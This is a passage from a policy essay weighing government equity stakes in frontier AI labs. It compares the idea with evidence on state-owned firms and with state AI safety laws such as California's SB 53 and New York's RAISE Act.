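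Others object to giving presidents more power. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that government ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could lead to an AI system that monitors citizens and enforces political conformity (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). From the left, the economist Dean Baker asked why any progressive would want to give Trump more control over private businesses.

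The government has already wanted less caution than a lab did. Anthropic spent months asking the Defense Department to promise not to use Claude for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and officials refused, according to PYMNTS. They said existing policy already prohibited such uses. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which a federal court in California ruled was unlawful retaliation in August 2026 (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*, 2026). The court could protect Anthropic because the government was an outsider. If the president's appointees had held half of the votes, they could have tried to elect directors who would drop the restrictions, and Anthropic might have had no reason to sue.

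The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders argues that the present arrangement is worse because fewer than a dozen technology magnates now decide the future of AI with no democratic input, whereas Congress and the president would choose the commissioners. Wilkins and Tucker concede more, accepting that one administration might use the fund to enrich the president's family and that another might be too timid to oppose managers. They want Congress to oversee the government's votes as it oversees regulation, and they note that AI companies already spend heavily on elections without any public stake. They also argue that a flawed institution can improve under a later government. Herbert Hoover created the Reconstruction Finance Corporation in 1932 to make emergency loans, and Franklin Roosevelt used it to build housing and power projects.

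That argument depends on the order in which governments take office. The next administration could improve a public fund, but it couldn't recall a dangerous model that the previous one had pushed a lab to release.

### How state shareholders have behaved

The closest evidence on governments that regulate what they own comes from American utilities and hospitals. In 2016 the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private facilities under the same environmental laws. Publicly owned power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely to break the Clean Air Act, and 20% less likely to pay a fine when they did. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones. Most of these facilities belonged to cities and counties, whose voters object to higher bills, so the conflict of interest differs from that of a profit-seeking fund, but regulators did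 go easier on other parts of government.

Research on sovereign wealth funds mostly measures financial performance. Bernardo Bortolotti, Veljko Fotak and William Megginson studied 1,018 investments by these funds in listed companies between 1980 and 2012. Share prices rose when a fund bought in, but by less than when a comparable private investor did, and sales growth and returns on assets fell over the next three years. The gap was wider where funds took board seats. The researchers attribute this to political influence. A cautious owner of an AI lab might want slower growth, so these results show that state owners change companies, but not that they make companies safer.

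Government ownership probably didn't cause a deadly safety failure at General Motors, but it didn't help anyone discover it. The US Treasury owned about 61% of GM after the company's 2009 bankruptcy, promised to stay out of daily management, and sold its last shares in December 2013. Two months later GM began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags, a defect that it eventually linked to 124 deaths. GM engineers had known of problems with the switch for years. The federal safety regulator had decided against a formal investigation in 2007, before the government owned any shares, and again in 2010, when it did.

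Volkswagen's state owner was more involved. The German state of Lower Saxony has 20% of the votes and two seats on the supervisory board, and Wilkins and Tucker list the company among those whose public owners limit the offshoring of jobs. But Volkswagen also fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. American researchers and regulators exposed it in 2015, while the state's premier, Stephan Weil, sat on the board. Weil let the company check his speech about the scandal before he gave it to the state parliament, and later defended this as a fact check. Lower Saxony's seats have given Volkswagen's workers real influence, but they did not protect the public from the cars' pollution.

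### What the law already does without shares

Several states now regulate frontier labs without owning any of them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

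These laws have some advantages over votes. They bind every large developer that does business in the state, whatever its share classes, and their requirements don't change when a new commission takes office. But they leave most decisions to the labs. Under SB 53, a lab can weaken its own framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Neither California nor New York lets officials stop a release. The bill New York's legislature first passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. Under both laws, the maximum fine for a violation starts at $1 million. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by Mowshowitz's account, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

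A public fund's directors would see confidential test results before a release, but a law could give regulators the same access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at operating nuclear plants and can order a plant to shut down whether or not the government owns it. Federal examiners also work inside the largest banks. Access doesn't guarantee that regulators will act, though. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved criticisms on file.

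The fund's votes matter most where no legislature has written a rule. Directors can replace the chief executive, move chips from product work to safety research, stop paying bonuses for early releases or turn down a military customer, all without having to prove that anyone broke a law. A commission could do this within weeks if it already had a majority on the board, while a statute can take years. It could also remove safeguards just as quickly. Four commissioners could agree to elect directors who would end a lab's outside testing, whereas repealing SB 53 would take a vote of California's legislature.
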